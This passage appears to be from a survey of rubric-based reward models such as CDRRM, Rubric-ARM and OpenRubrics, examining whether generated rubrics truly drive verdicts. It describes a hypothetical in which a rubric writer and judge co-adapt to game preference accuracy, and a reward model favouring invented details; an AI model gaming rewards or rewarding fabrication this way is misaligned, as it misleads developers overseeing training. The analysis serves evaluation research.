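Anyone can read the criteria these systems produce, but it is less certain that the criteria are the reason for the verdict, especially when the rubric writer has seen the responses. In an example from *CDRRM*, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One response is a short paragraph, and the other is long, full of headings, and breaks off mid-sentence. The generated rubric requires a summary that isn't cut off mid-sentence and forbids headings and bullet points that the user didn't request.

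The verdict for the short response is right. But hardly anyone would write the rule about broken sentences before seeing one, and many good executive summaries have headings. The rubric's writer may have preferred the short response first and then described the other one's faults as rules. A person reading the rubric can't tell whether this happened, and the rules may not suit the next pair of responses to the same prompt.

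Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM avoid this problem because their rubric writers are given only the prompt. Rubric-ARM has a different problem. Its reward depends on whether the judge picks the preferred response, and the writer and judge adapt to each other. Suppose raters of travel advice tend to prefer long answers. The writer could produce "the response should be thorough" for travel prompts, and the judge could learn to respond to that phrase by picking the longer answer. Accuracy would rise, and the rubric would look sensible. ARGO also trains its rubric writer to reproduce choices, but its judge model stays fixed, so the rubric's words are more likely to keep their ordinary meaning.

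One result suggests that trained judges may not depend much on their criteria. *CDRRM* reports that when criteria were deleted from existing rubrics and the judge was retrained, accuracy on held-out pairs never fell by more than 0.42 points from 95.65%. The paper explains this by saying that many of the criteria were redundant. But accuracy would also have held up if the judge had learned from the labels which responses people prefer and made little use of the rubric. Replacing the criteria with ones from an unrelated prompt would help separate the two explanations, because a judge that relies on its rubric should then do much worse.

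Rubrics can also inherit a reward model's biases through the training labels. *OpenRubrics* used two reward models, one of them a version of Skywork-V2, to rank responses to its science and medical prompts. A language model then wrote criteria to explain each ranking, and a filter kept only the rubrics that picked the same winner. Wang and colleagues found a preference in the Skywork-V2 family for invented details about events that never happened. If a response with such details won, the filter would keep a rubric that rewarded "specific supporting information" and reject one that penalized fabrication.

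Such a fault is easier to correct in some designs than in others. Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM write the rubric before any response exists, so a developer can store it, edit it and use the edited version for every response to that prompt. But if the same bad criterion appears across thousands of prompts, the fault is in the weights of the model that writes the rubrics, and the developer has to filter its output or retrain it. The same is true of UniCreative, which writes new criteria for each creative request. CDRRM writes a rubric for each pair of responses, so developers can't practically review the rubrics during training.

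R3 leaves the most control with people, because the user supplies the criteria. The remaining risk is that training on other people's rubrics teaches the judge fixed meanings for words such as "concise". A developer can check for this by giving "concise" an unusual definition, such as exactly three sentences, and seeing whether the verdicts follow it.
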